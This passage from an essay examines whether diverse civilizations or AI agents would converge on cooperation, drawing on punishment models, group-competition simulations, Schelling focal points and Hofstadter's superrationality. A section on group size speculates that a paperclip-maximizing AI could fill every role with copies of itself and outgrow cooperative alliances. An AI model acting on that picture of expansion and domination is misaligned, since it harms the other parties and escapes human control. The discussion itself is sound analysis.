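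Stevens does not identify the simulations behind his claim that a small share of super cooperators can flip a network. When readers asked for his sources, he wrote that he had trouble finding the papers and that the relevant search term was "third-party punishment". Two of the papers he links, both described above, do not establish the claim. Jordan and colleagues study why an individual would punish, and Chen, Szolnoki and Perc have cooperators share the punishing rather than leave it to a few enthusiasts.

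A network could help because, if people deal only with their neighbours, a small cluster of punishing cooperators can be well above the threshold locally while making up a tiny part of the whole population. Free-riders at the edge of the cluster would be punished heavily, so the cluster might spread. It might also shrink, since the cooperators at the edge have free-riders for neighbours and lose the most by punishing.

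*The nature of human altruism* (2003), a review by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, partly supports Stevens. It concludes that in some environments a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, but that in others a few egoists can induce many altruists to defect. If small groups can move a population toward either outcome, their influence is no reason to expect cooperation more often than defection.

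### Punishment can support almost any behaviour

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of culture, raised a more general difficulty in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

Suppose a group's custom is for each member to burn 12 tokens every morning, which benefits nobody. If three observers each fine a refuser 6 tokens with probability q, refusing saves 12 tokens but costs 18q on average, so everyone should burn the tokens when q is above 2/3. This is the same condition as before because it depends only on the individual's cost and the expected fines, not on whether the act helps the group.

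Boyd and Richerson also showed how punishers could keep each other punishing. If people punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish, then obeying the rule and punishing others can be each person's best choice. Even a custom that harms everyone who follows it can then persist indefinitely.

This result resembles the folk theorem, under which repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. A large, stable group with vigorous enforcement may therefore be enforcing something other than cooperation. If agents trying to predict a distant group's conventions learned that its members punish violations, they would still know very little about what counts as a violation.

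### Whether competition selects for cooperation

One reply to Boyd and Richerson is that groups with useful customs should outcompete groups that burn their tokens. *Super-Additive Cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2024) tested a version of this idea with computer models of 40 groups of 24 individuals. Individuals in pairs took turns sending each other resources, which doubled in value on the way. Both did well if both were generous, but each did better in the short run by keeping everything.

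Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation when pairs met only once. The groups were usually too similar for competition to favour the cooperative ones, and cooperative groups could lose even when there were real differences. Winning could also reduce those differences, because a group that replaces the loser with an offshoot of itself may next compete against that offshoot, which is just as cooperative.

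Repeated meetings without group competition didn't work either. The models let individuals send any amount, so a player could answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. Pairs that include such a player tend to settle at middling amounts.

Cooperation often evolved when the models combined both conditions, but usually only within groups. Individuals tended to evolve to answer a fellow member's gift with a larger one and an outsider's gift with a smaller one. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when members of two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Perepka and the Ngenika, played the game once. This is a problem for the idea of one great cluster, because the process that produced cooperation depended on rival groups and made individuals uncooperative towards them.

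Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, is more optimistic about competition. He imagines foragers whose success varies with luck. One who has a large haul can give away the last part of it, which is worth little to her, and the neighbour she saves can return the favour when their luck reverses. Foragers who refuse to share die in their first bad season. Vallstrom expects the same pressure to act on societies and artificial intelligences, and cooperation to become easier as they grow richer.

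If each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, a rich agent loses much less by giving than a poor one gains. An agent with 100 units that gives one away loses about a seventieth of a doubling, while a recipient who had one unit gains a whole doubling. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values the hundredth unit as much as the first, so it loses as much by giving a unit away when it is rich as when it is poor. The foragers shared because they needed their neighbours' help in bad seasons, and a society rich enough to survive any bad season alone no longer has that reason.

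Vallstrom's evidence from people is also mixed. He points to experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People reject unfair offers less often when the sum is large. He counts this as greater cooperation, but it could equally mean that they can't afford to refuse. In some of the same experiments, proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew.

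Competition is most likely to favour cooperation when the competitors have similar strength, meet repeatedly and can remember who cheated them. Even an agent stronger than any single rival then has to worry that several weaker ones will combine against it. That threat disappears if one agent becomes stronger than every possible coalition, however strongly competition favoured cooperation until then.

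### Which group would be the largest

Stevens expects the largest group of cooperators to exceed the largest group of defectors because defectors have to guard against each other. Suppose ten defectors have 10 units of resources each and use 40 per cent of those resources to watch their partners. They can put 60 units into growth, while ten cooperators who have the same resources and trust one another can put in nearly 100. Other things being equal, the cooperators should grow faster.

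This works against a gang of mutually suspicious raiders, but a group can exploit everyone else while its own members cooperate well with one another. The clearest case is an agent like the paperclip maker, whose copies have no reason to betray one another. Human empires have had to rely on generals who might seize power and officials who might keep the taxes. An artificial intelligence that could fill both jobs with copies of itself would avoid much of this problem. It could then put nearly all of its resources into growth, while an alliance of very different minds would have to use some of theirs to negotiate and enforce agreements.

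Stevens's comparison of defectors to cancer has the same weakness. A tumour usually destroys itself by killing its host, because its cells need the organs they are damaging, but a civilization that overruns its neighbours doesn't necessarily need them alive. Some cancers also outlive their hosts by spreading from one animal to another, and one that passes between dogs has survived for thousands of years.

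The success of multicellular life is better evidence that cooperation can build very large things, but that cooperation depends partly on kinship. Rood's *Multicellular Cooperation Curbs Cheating* describes an experiment with bread mould in which more cheaters arose when the cells were less related. Colonies that evolved under those conditions were less likely to produce spores. There are exceptions, such as laboratory yeast whose clusters sink faster by clumping together with unrelated neighbours, even though free-riding single cells get the same benefit. Still, the mould experiment suggests that near-identical members are easier to keep from cheating, which favours the agent that copies itself over the diverse cluster Stevens has in mind.

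"Largest" is also ambiguous. Single-celled organisms far outnumber multicellular ones, but plants make up most of the living mass on Earth. Similarly, an alliance might include the most civilizations while a single expanding agent held the most territory. An agent deciding whom to fear or please would probably care more about territory and weapons than about the number of members.

The territory a civilization gains depends heavily on how fast it expands. Vallstrom points out that no civilization can keep growing exponentially, because settlements take up space and later settlers have to travel past them. In three dimensions, the volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of the distance it has travelled, so a conqueror whose frontier advances twice as fast as an alliance's will hold eight times the volume after the same time. An alliance that stops to reach an understanding with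 each civilization it meets could easily be slower. It might make up for this if its new members were already expanding in their own regions, since it would gain their territory without having to cross it first.

Vallstrom doubts that either kind of expansion would happen. If extra resources bring diminishing returns, advanced societies may have no reason to colonize whole galaxies, which would explain why we see no sign of them. He thinks they might share information and help one another when helping takes few resources. They would then be cooperating without outgrowing anyone, and a single society that did want to expand would find most of the galaxy empty.

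Distance would eventually cause trouble for the expanding agent too. Copies a thousand light years apart would have to wait two thousand years for the answer to a question. If their aims diverged in the meantime, they would become separate agents with reasons to compete, and the original would have to guard against its own copies. How large the agent could grow would depend on how long its copies shared the same aims.

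## Focal points and why agents pick the same one

Even if cooperators outgrew defectors, an agent that wanted to act as a cooperator would still have to work out which convention the others follow. People often solve small problems like this without communicating, and whether very different minds could do the same depends partly on how people do it.

### Schelling's questions

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. He describes a man who loses his wife in a department store. The man can't just predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. It also helps if there is only one such place, so the lost-and-found office is a good choice unless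 the store has several.

Schelling put a series of puzzles to an informal sample of people, many of them students at Yale. Each person tried to give the same answer as others they couldn't contact.

| Question | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Name a sum of money, which you receive if you all match | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
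| Split $100 into two piles the same way as your partner | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Write a positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Choose a place to meet in New York | Grand Central Station | More than half |

Almost everyone also chose noon as the time to meet in New York. Two people drawn at random from this sample would have matched on heads or tails about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two people tossing coins. In the grid, about a third of pairs would have both ticked the top left square, whereas pairs ticking at random would match on any square one time in sixteen.

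Schelling thought that finding these answers depended on imagination more than logic. The clue might be a precedent, a symmetry, an analogy or an accident of layout. He also tested people with maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all went to different ones.

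### How people find the same option

Perhaps people say "heads" because it comes to mind first. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) examined this by comparing people who picked freely with people who tried to match each other. Those trying to match agreed more often. Economists now say an option has primary salience if it appeals to people who are just picking, and secondary salience if people choose it because they expect others to pick it.

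Level-k theories offer one explanation of how people match, and they build on this distinction. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them. A level-1 player chooses what they expect level-0 players to pick, a level-2 player chooses what they expect level-1 players to choose, and so on. If 40 per cent of people would freely name Paris from a list of cities, and fewer would name any other, then level-1 players choose Paris, and so do players at every higher level. The theory predicts that people trying to match will choose whatever they think is the most popular free pick.

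The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different explanation, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" She looks for a rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it, and then follows it. Given the list Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, she might choose Calais because it is the only city that is not a capital, even though hardly anyone would pick it for its own sake.

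*Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes a 2010 study in which Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested the two theories with lists like this. In England, 51 per cent of people guessed that a partner picking freely from the list above would pick Paris, and 61 per cent chose Paris when trying to match, which fits level-k reasoning. In the Netherlands, the list was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17 per cent guessed that a partner picking freely would pick Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match, which fits team reasoning.

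Bardsley and colleagues took this as evidence of considerable skill, because most people in each place used the same method as those around them. But the two groups saw different lists, so the difference between them may have come from the lists rather than the people. If it did come from the people, a Dutch player might choose Calais while her English partner chose Paris, and they would fail to coordinate even though each method works well within its own group.

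Gneezy and Rottenstreich changed the lists more systematically. They gave students in San Diego three shuffled cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city, and offered them $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. Other students guessed what a partner had freely picked, or tried to identify the card that was different from the rest. These are the percentages who chose the city:

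| Cards | Guessing a partner's free pick | Trying to match | Finding the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |

Most students chose the city when the presidents were obscure. When both presidents were famous, the students' choices were spread across the cards, and a random pair would have matched only about a third of the time, no better than chance. If all the students had tried to choose the odd one out, pairs given the Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai cards would have matched about 87 per cent of the time.

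So the students could see which card was different, but they didn't use that to match when they could choose by fame instead. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people reason as a team when nothing on the list is famous, and mostly guess what others will pick when something is. *Epistemic Foundations of Salience-Based Coordination* (2021) gives a more general account, in which the method people use depends on what they know. In this account, guessing what others will pick suits cases where one party knows more than the other, and Bacharach's approach suits cases where both know the same things.

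### Why rationality alone doesn't pick an option

Both explanations assume that people are drawn to certain options or share a way of reasoning. In *Rationality and Salience*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1989) asks whether perfectly rational agents would have any reason to choose an option merely because it stands out.

In her example, a kidnapper puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. They go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. Both then hear a radio report about a party where the President's wife will serve red food on red tablecloths. Red now stands out, and this is common knowledge between them. They also have common knowledge that both reason perfectly and want to live, but they know nothing about how people usually behave in such cases. Gilbert's argument can be set out as follows:

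1. Sally has a reason to press red only if she has a reason to expect Joe to press it.
2. Joe has a reason to press red only if he has a reason to expect Sally to press it.
3. Neither has anything to go on except the other's reasoning.
4. When Sally works through Joe's reasoning, she finds him wondering what she will do, and he finds the same when he works through hers.
5. Neither of them therefore arrives at a reason to press red.

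Putting the argument in terms of probabilities doesn't help. Sally could decide that Joe is 90 per cent likely to press red, but she has no more reason to believe that than to believe he is 90 per cent likely to press blue. Gilbert also imagines the radio announcing that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red would then stand out even more, but pressing it would be a mistake.

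The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that people have a reason to choose the salient option because doing so is the only way, or the most reliable way, to coordinate. Gilbert answers that Sally and Joe would coordinate just as well if they both pressed blue. Red's salience may be the only thing that could help them, but that doesn't show that it actually helps.

Another philosopher, David Gauthier, suggested that each player should treat the problem as a choice between the salient option and a random one. If both press red, they are certain to match, and if either presses at random, they have a one in four chance. Pressing red is never worse and sometimes better. But this works only if each expects the other to see the problem the same way. If Sally thought of it as a choice between blue and a random colour, by the same arithmetic she should press blue.

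Team reasoning has a similar problem. Sally and Joe might both ask what they should do together, but Sally can't be sure that Joe is asking this. Even if he is, there may be several good rules. They would be saved if they both pressed the colour that stands out, or if they both pressed the colour that comes first alphabetically.

David Lewis thought that people choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no stronger reason to choose anything else. This explanation relies on a psychological tendency, but even a very slight one is enough for people to coordinate. Suppose Sally thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that Joe will press red on impulse, and that otherwise he will press at random. Red then gives her a 28 per cent chance of matching him, and each of the other colours gives her 24 per cent, so she should press red. If Joe thinks the same about her, he should press red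 too. If each can also follow the other's reasoning, they can be practically certain of matching.

Gilbert accepts that this could happen, even if neither person has such an impulse but each wrongly believes the other does. She thinks it is more likely that people feel a pull towards the salient option, see no reason to resist it, and later mistake the pull for a reason. Even if her objection is right, perfect reasoners could turn a slight tendency into near-certain coordination, but they would first have to know which option the tendency favours, and they can't deduce that from each other's rationality.

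### What greater intelligence would add

A more intelligent agent might detect weaker tendencies in others and work out their effects more accurately. But it would still need evidence about them, and people get most of that evidence from a shared way of life. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in an interview that Grand Central was the obvious place to meet in New York in the 1950s because most students in New England went to all-male or all-female colleges. Couples met in New York, and the trains all went to Grand Central. When he later tried the question on students, they almost never gave that answer, presumably because they no longer took the train to meet their dates and not because they reasoned less well.

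Knowledge that the other party lacks may be of no use. Schelling expects ordinary people who are lost and trying to meet in a circular area to head for the centre. In an irregular area, only someone with mathematical training would think of meeting at the centre of gravity. A mathematician whose partner has never heard of the centre of gravity should ignore that point and try to guess where the partner will go.

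More information can make a focal point disappear. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to propose shares of a $25 tax bill without conferring. Most respondents proposed $10 and $15, in proportion to the incomes. Schelling then added details about family size and spending habits, and most respondents at both income levels proposed an equal split. With so many facts that might matter, income no longer stood out. An agent that noticed a thousand relevant facts might have the same problem, unless it knew which of them the other party would think important.

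### When the parties prefer different options

Some conventions would probably suit one cooperating civilization better than another. Schelling tested a similar conflict of interest by changing the prizes in heads or tails. If both players said heads, A received $3 and B $2, and if both said tails, A received $2 and B $3. Still, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. Random pairs of A's and B's from this sample would match about 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent when the prizes were equal.

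The gains went almost entirely to the side that the focal point favoured. Over all possible pairs, A's would average $1.66 and B's $1.25, which is what each would expect if both tossed coins. A B who knew how the A's were choosing would still do best to say heads, which would bring him $1.45 on average, compared with 82 cents for tails. He would accept the worse deal because he would be unlikely to match an A by saying tails.

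Players often coordinated on focal points in some of Schelling's other unequal games. When two commanders had to choose a boundary without fighting, 14 of the 22 people on one side drew it exactly along a river. The 15 people across both sides who didn't use the river drew 14 different lines. In another puzzle, a mediator suggested that a man who had lost $16 keep $11 and give the finder $5, and all 15 players across both roles accepted. The mediator had no authority, but his figures were the only ones that both sides had in view.

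Knowing more was sometimes a disadvantage. In a version of the parachute problem, A knew where B had landed, but B didn't know where A was, and both knew this. Nearly all the A's walked the whole way, while most of the B's stayed put. A highly intelligent agent that could predict a simpler one might also have to do most of the adapting, at least when it wanted to coordinate more than it minded adapting.

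In later experiments, reported in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had people play coordination games with recognizable labels, including one about Chicago skyscrapers. The labels worked well when both players received the same payoff. When the payoffs differed by even a tiny amount, the labels lost much of their effect and players often failed to match.

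A tiny difference can do this because it gives players something else to reason about. Suppose that matching on X pays A $5.10 and B $5, that matching on Y pays the reverse, and that naive players choose the option that is better for themselves 60 per cent of the time. If A reasons one step ahead and assumes B is naive, she expects to make 0.6 × 5 = $3.00 from Y and 0.4 × 5.10 = $2.04 from X, so she chooses Y. If B reasons the same way, he chooses X, and both get nothing.

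If the better option pays $10 instead of $5.10, X is worth 0.4 × 10 = $4.00 to A, so she chooses X while B chooses Y. They fail to match again, but for the opposite reason. Crawford and colleagues found that failures to match varied in complicated ways with the size of the payoff difference, and they thought this pointed to level-k reasoning of this kind.

In 2013, Andrea Isoni and colleagues published experiments on tacit bargaining, in which people divide something without communicating. They also found that conflicting interests weakened focal points but did not eliminate their effect. If ten cents can disturb a convention between two students in the same city, civilizations with much more at stake would need either a very strong focal point or a much stronger desire to agree than to get their own way.

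### Minds that share no culture

Civilizations that had never met would have nothing like Grand Central to rely on. Crawford and colleagues note that traditional game theory ignores labels and considers only payoffs. That describes human coordination poorly, but it may be about right for complete strangers, who could use only features that any mind would find in the situation itself. If they all gave the same answer to a moral question, as Critch proposes, that answer would also have to rest on such features.

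Symmetry is a plausible reason for agents to pick the same focal point. Every reasonable way of finding the middle of a circle leads to the same point, so two minds could meet there even if they had different ideas of what a middle is. But a triangle's balance point, the centre of the largest circle that fits inside it and the point equally far from its three corners coincide only if its sides are equal. Civilizations differ in size, age and needs, so their situation is more like a triangle with unequal sides, where different ideas of the middle lead to different points.

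Simplicity is an unreliable guide to what other agents will choose, because what seems simple can depend on how they count. In Schelling's question about money, 38 of 41 people named a power of ten, but powers of ten seem round mainly because people have ten fingers. A species with eight fingers might prefer 262,144, which is a one followed by six zeros in base eight. The number 1 is a safer choice because it is the first positive whole number in any notation.

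Computer scientists have a more general measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the thing is. But that amount can easily be larger than the difference in length between two short programs. Two civilizations might therefore agree that a very complicated convention is not the obvious one, but disagree about which of several simple ones is the simplest.

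Efficiency has the advantage of depending on what the parties want and not on how they describe it. If one option gives everyone 10 and all the others give everyone less, people usually choose it, and other minds might well do the same. Even then, a safer option may compete with it, as hunting hare does in the stag hunt.

The larger problem is that there may be more than one efficient option. Suppose two options give each player 10, a third gives each 9, nothing else distinguishes them, and players get nothing unless they choose the same one. Players who choose at random between the two best options match half the time, so each expects 5. Both would do better to choose the third option, which is slightly worse but is the only one worth 9. With a hundred options worth 10, choosing at random gives each player an expected 0.1, and both would do better with any unique option worth more than that.

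Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three options, two of which were equivalent. They found that people were less inclined to reason as a team when the unique option was worse for everyone than the others, and more inclined when it gave the players more equal payoffs. A player who reasons in levels could easily miss the unique option in the example above, because she would expect a naive partner to choose one of the 10s. Two very capable agents could also miss it if each was unsure whether the other preferred the highest payoff or the best chance of matching.

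There are many more efficient options when agents have to divide something. If two civilizations have 100 units to share, every division that leaves nothing over is efficient, because neither can get more unless the other gets less. Even in whole units, there are 101 such divisions. If the two are alike enough, an equal split is the obvious choice. Otherwise, aiming for efficiency would prevent waste but would not determine which of the 101 divisions to choose, and rival bargaining rules select different ones.

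## Superrationality, or cooperating because others reason alike

Focal points help people who want to match each other, but not two players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would still gain by defecting. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that fully rational players would cooperate anyway, even in a single round with a stranger. He argued this in two 1983 columns for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

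### Hofstadter's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The problem has one rational answer, just as a sum in arithmetic does.
2. All the players are fully rational, and they all know this about one another.
3. All the players will therefore give the same answer.
4. Each player does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
5. The rational answer is therefore to cooperate.

Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. He compares them to a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different states who both divide 507 by 13. If they calculate correctly, both will write 39, although neither influences the other. Suppose the girl first gets 49, then finds and corrects her mistake. Her correction doesn't change the boy's answer, but she now expects it to be 39. Similarly, a player who realises that cooperating is rational should expect the others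 to have realised it too, even if their answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk.

The comparison supports the third step better than the fifth. A conventional game theorist can agree that rational players will all give the same answer, and add that the answer is to defect, because defecting is better whatever the others do. On this view, universal cooperation was never possible for rational players, so its higher payoff is irrelevant to what they should do. Hofstadter's players choose their answer by asking which one they would like everyone to give. He needs to justify this method, because the children can't work out 507 divided by 13 by asking which answer they would like both of them to get.

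### The trial with twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends. Each had to answer C or D without consulting anyone, and that answer would be their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were the usual $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Any one cooperator would have received $39 by defecting instead.

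David Policansky, one of the defectors, compared the problem to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the decision, but he couldn't justify cooperating because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner tried to work out what the others would anticipate, found that the reasoning never ended, and defected with regret. Axelrod, who had run the tournaments of the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

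The cooperators' reasons varied. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sells it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to name him as a defector. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Hofstadter had expected most participants to cooperate, and he thought even those who did had the wrong reasons.

The friends' situation differed slightly from the one in Hofstadter's argument. His letter told them that they were all very bright, but he later wished he had also stressed that they were all rational and should decide by reasoning alone. Any friend who doubted that the others would decide this way had little reason to expect them to give the same answer. Even so, the result counts against the idea that clever people will discover superrationality for themselves. None of the cooperators Hofstadter quotes gave his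 argument as a reason.

### When the best common rule is a lottery

Superrational players don't always take the same action. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers twenty people who can't communicate with each other a chance to win a billion dollars. Each may send a telegram, and if exactly one person does, that person wins the billion. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

The players can solve this by all following the same random rule. If each sends a telegram with probability p, the chance that exactly one arrives is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. This is highest, at about 38 per cent, when p is 1/20, and falls to 27 per cent when p is 1/10 and 31 per cent when it is 1/40. With the best rule, each player has a little under a 2 per cent chance of winning the billion.

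The rule is hard to keep. Suppose the players roll twenty-sided dice, and one of them rolls a number that means she shouldn't reply. If she follows the rule, she is certain to get nothing. If she sends a telegram anyway while the others follow their rolls, she has a 38 per cent chance of winning. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores an unlucky roll never really decided to follow the die.

That may be too quick, because the players with unlucky rolls are now all in the same position. If they all rolled again, each would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of winning, which is better than none. But the overall chance that exactly one telegram arrives would drop from 38 to 28 per cent, and another round of rolls would lower it further. To keep to the best rule, the players have to keep reasoning as they did before the first roll, when all twenty were in the same position.

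The same method can favor random play in a prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, two players who each cooperate with probability p expect 1 + 3p − p² each. This is highest, at 3, when both are certain to cooperate. If a lone defector gets 10 instead of 5, the formula becomes 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest when p is two-thirds. Each then expects about 3.67, so superrational players would defect a third of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general condition for symmetric games: random play can beat mutual cooperation if the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs exceeds what each gets when both cooperate.

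Hofstadter also invited his readers to enter a real lottery. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and each reader could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think about it seriously. If each had rolled a 6,667-sided die and entered once only if a particular number came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000.

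More than 2,000 people replied. The 1,133 who claimed one entry each would have reduced the prize to about $880 by themselves. Fourteen others claimed a googolplex of entries, a number with more zeros than the visible universe has atoms, which made the prize effectively zero. Just one of those postcards would have had the same effect, however many other readers had rolled dice.

### Causes and evidence

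Nagel's reason for defecting is the basis of causal decision theory, under which an agent should judge each option by what it would cause. Since neither player can affect the other's choice, each should defect. The game theorist Ken Binmore recalls his mother asking, when he misbehaved, what would happen if everybody behaved like that. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he answers, "I am not everybody; I am just me." In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he calls the argument for cooperating in a single round the Symmetry Fallacy and credits it to Anatol Rapoport, the psychologist who entered tit for tat in Axelrod's tournament.

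Hofstadter could reply by appealing to evidential decision theory. An agent who follows this theory judges each option by what she should expect to happen given that she chooses it, whether or not her choice is the cause. If two players reason alike, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

How strong must this evidence be? Let p be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as she does, whichever choice that is. If she cooperates, she expects 3p. If she defects, she gets 1 when he also defects and 5 when he doesn't, so she expects p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which means that p must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The threshold depends on the payoffs:

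| Both cooperate | Lone defector | Both defect | Lone cooperator | Cooperate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 71% |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50.05% |

The payoffs in the last row come from Newcomb's problem. A person can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes brings her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, but people who take only the opaque box usually leave with more money if the predictor is reliable.

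David Lewis argued that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. José Luis Bermúdez disagrees, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis against him. If Lewis is right, the dispute doesn't require a nearly perfect predictor. With the payoffs in the last row, an evidential reasoner should cooperate even if the other player's choice matches hers only slightly more than half the time.

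The evidential case is strongest for exact copies. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two identical halves, in which his double throws a stone if he does. He admits that he doesn't cause his double's throw, but says he "quasi-causes" it. In his view, this is just as good as causing it if he wants to be sure it happens.

Two copies who reason evidentially get 3 each, while two who reason causally get 1 each. A causal decision theorist can say that the cooperators were lucky in their partners and that either would have got 5 by defecting. An evidential theorist can answer that 5 was never available to someone playing against her exact copy. Both would advise an engineer programming the two copies beforehand to make them cooperate, because her decision causes both of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each view still has committed supporters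 despite increasingly sophisticated work on the problem.

### How alike the players must be

Few agents will meet an exact copy. With other partners, an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if her choice makes a large enough difference to what she should expect of them. Frequent matching isn't enough, because two people can make the same choice for unrelated reasons. Suppose nine people in ten cooperate whatever anyone else does. A player who cooperates will match her partner 90 per cent of the time and expect a payoff of 2.7, but she would expect 4.6 by defecting.

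Whether she should cooperate depends on what share of possible partners reason as she does, and would therefore choose whatever she chose. Suppose the rest would act the same way regardless. If they all defect, she should cooperate when more than a third of possible partners reason as she does. If they all cooperate, the share has to be above half, because she could then gain by exploiting them. The required share is much lower when she gives up little compared with what her partner gains. If cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 10, more than one in ten is enough.

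Hofstadter's trial can't show what this share was among his friends, because in any single group a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among the others than a defector does, however strongly their choices are connected. Comparing many pairs would be more informative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twins are more likely than strangers to cooperate with each other in experiments, but there is no suggestion that superrational reasoning is why. Twins may cooperate more because they care more about each other.

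For minds with different origins, the share is even harder to estimate. They would all agree that 507 divided by 13 is 39, but they might not agree on how to make decisions. Philosophers with similar educations have disagreed for decades about causal and evidential reasoning. A superrational civilization that met one that used causal decision theory would get the lone cooperator's payoff, however intelligent both were. Even if greater intelligence led all minds to the same decision theory, it might be causal decision theory, in which case they would all defect.

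Hofstadter also worried that symmetry could spread doubt. His friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people who each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt, so holding back is the best choice for anyone who is sure the others will hold back too.

Hofstadter describes a player who suspects that someone might waver, notices that this makes her waver, and infers that everyone is wavering. He thinks brighter players would see the danger sooner and be more likely to press. But slight doubts shouldn't lead players who do the arithmetic to press. If each of the others is 99 per cent likely to hold back, there is about an 83 per cent chance that all nineteen will, and holding back is worth $826 on average. Pressing is better only when each is less than about 89 per cent likely to hold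 back.

### Knowing your own inclination

Scott Buresh, another of Hofstadter's friends, used his own mind as a sample. He found that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and accurately predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn more by defecting against that many cooperators, so he defected.

His case points to a difficulty for the evidential argument. Suppose two players always share an inclination, equally likely to be towards cooperating or defecting, and each independently acts on it 90 per cent of the time. They will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time. A player who reasons evidentially and doesn't know her inclination should therefore cooperate, since 82 per cent is above the 5/7 threshold.

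Now suppose she notices that she is inclined to cooperate. The other player must share this inclination, so he is 90 per cent likely to cooperate whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 to her and defecting 4.6. If she is instead inclined to defect, he is only 10 per cent likely to cooperate, and cooperating is worth 0.3 and defecting 1.4, so she should defect in either case.

Hofstadter replies to Buresh that other calculating people will be making the same calculation. If two exact copies examine their inclinations and both decide to defect, they get 1 each. Their final decisions are still connected, even after both have discovered their inclinations. This reply works if the players share all their reasoning, up to the last step, but not if they share only an early impulse and reason independently from there, as in the example. An agent that understood itself very well might therefore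 find that its choices were evidence only about agents very like it.

Cooperators can also benefit from assuming that others are like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes on a version of the prisoner's dilemma that players can decline to enter. People tend to predict others' behavior from their own, so those who intend to cooperate expect cooperation and enter more often, while those who intend to defect expect defection and stay out. Under some conditions, cooperators therefore earned more than defectors, without relying on judgments of their partners' characters. But entering on this assumption is profitable only if cooperators are common enough.

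### Who is in the same position

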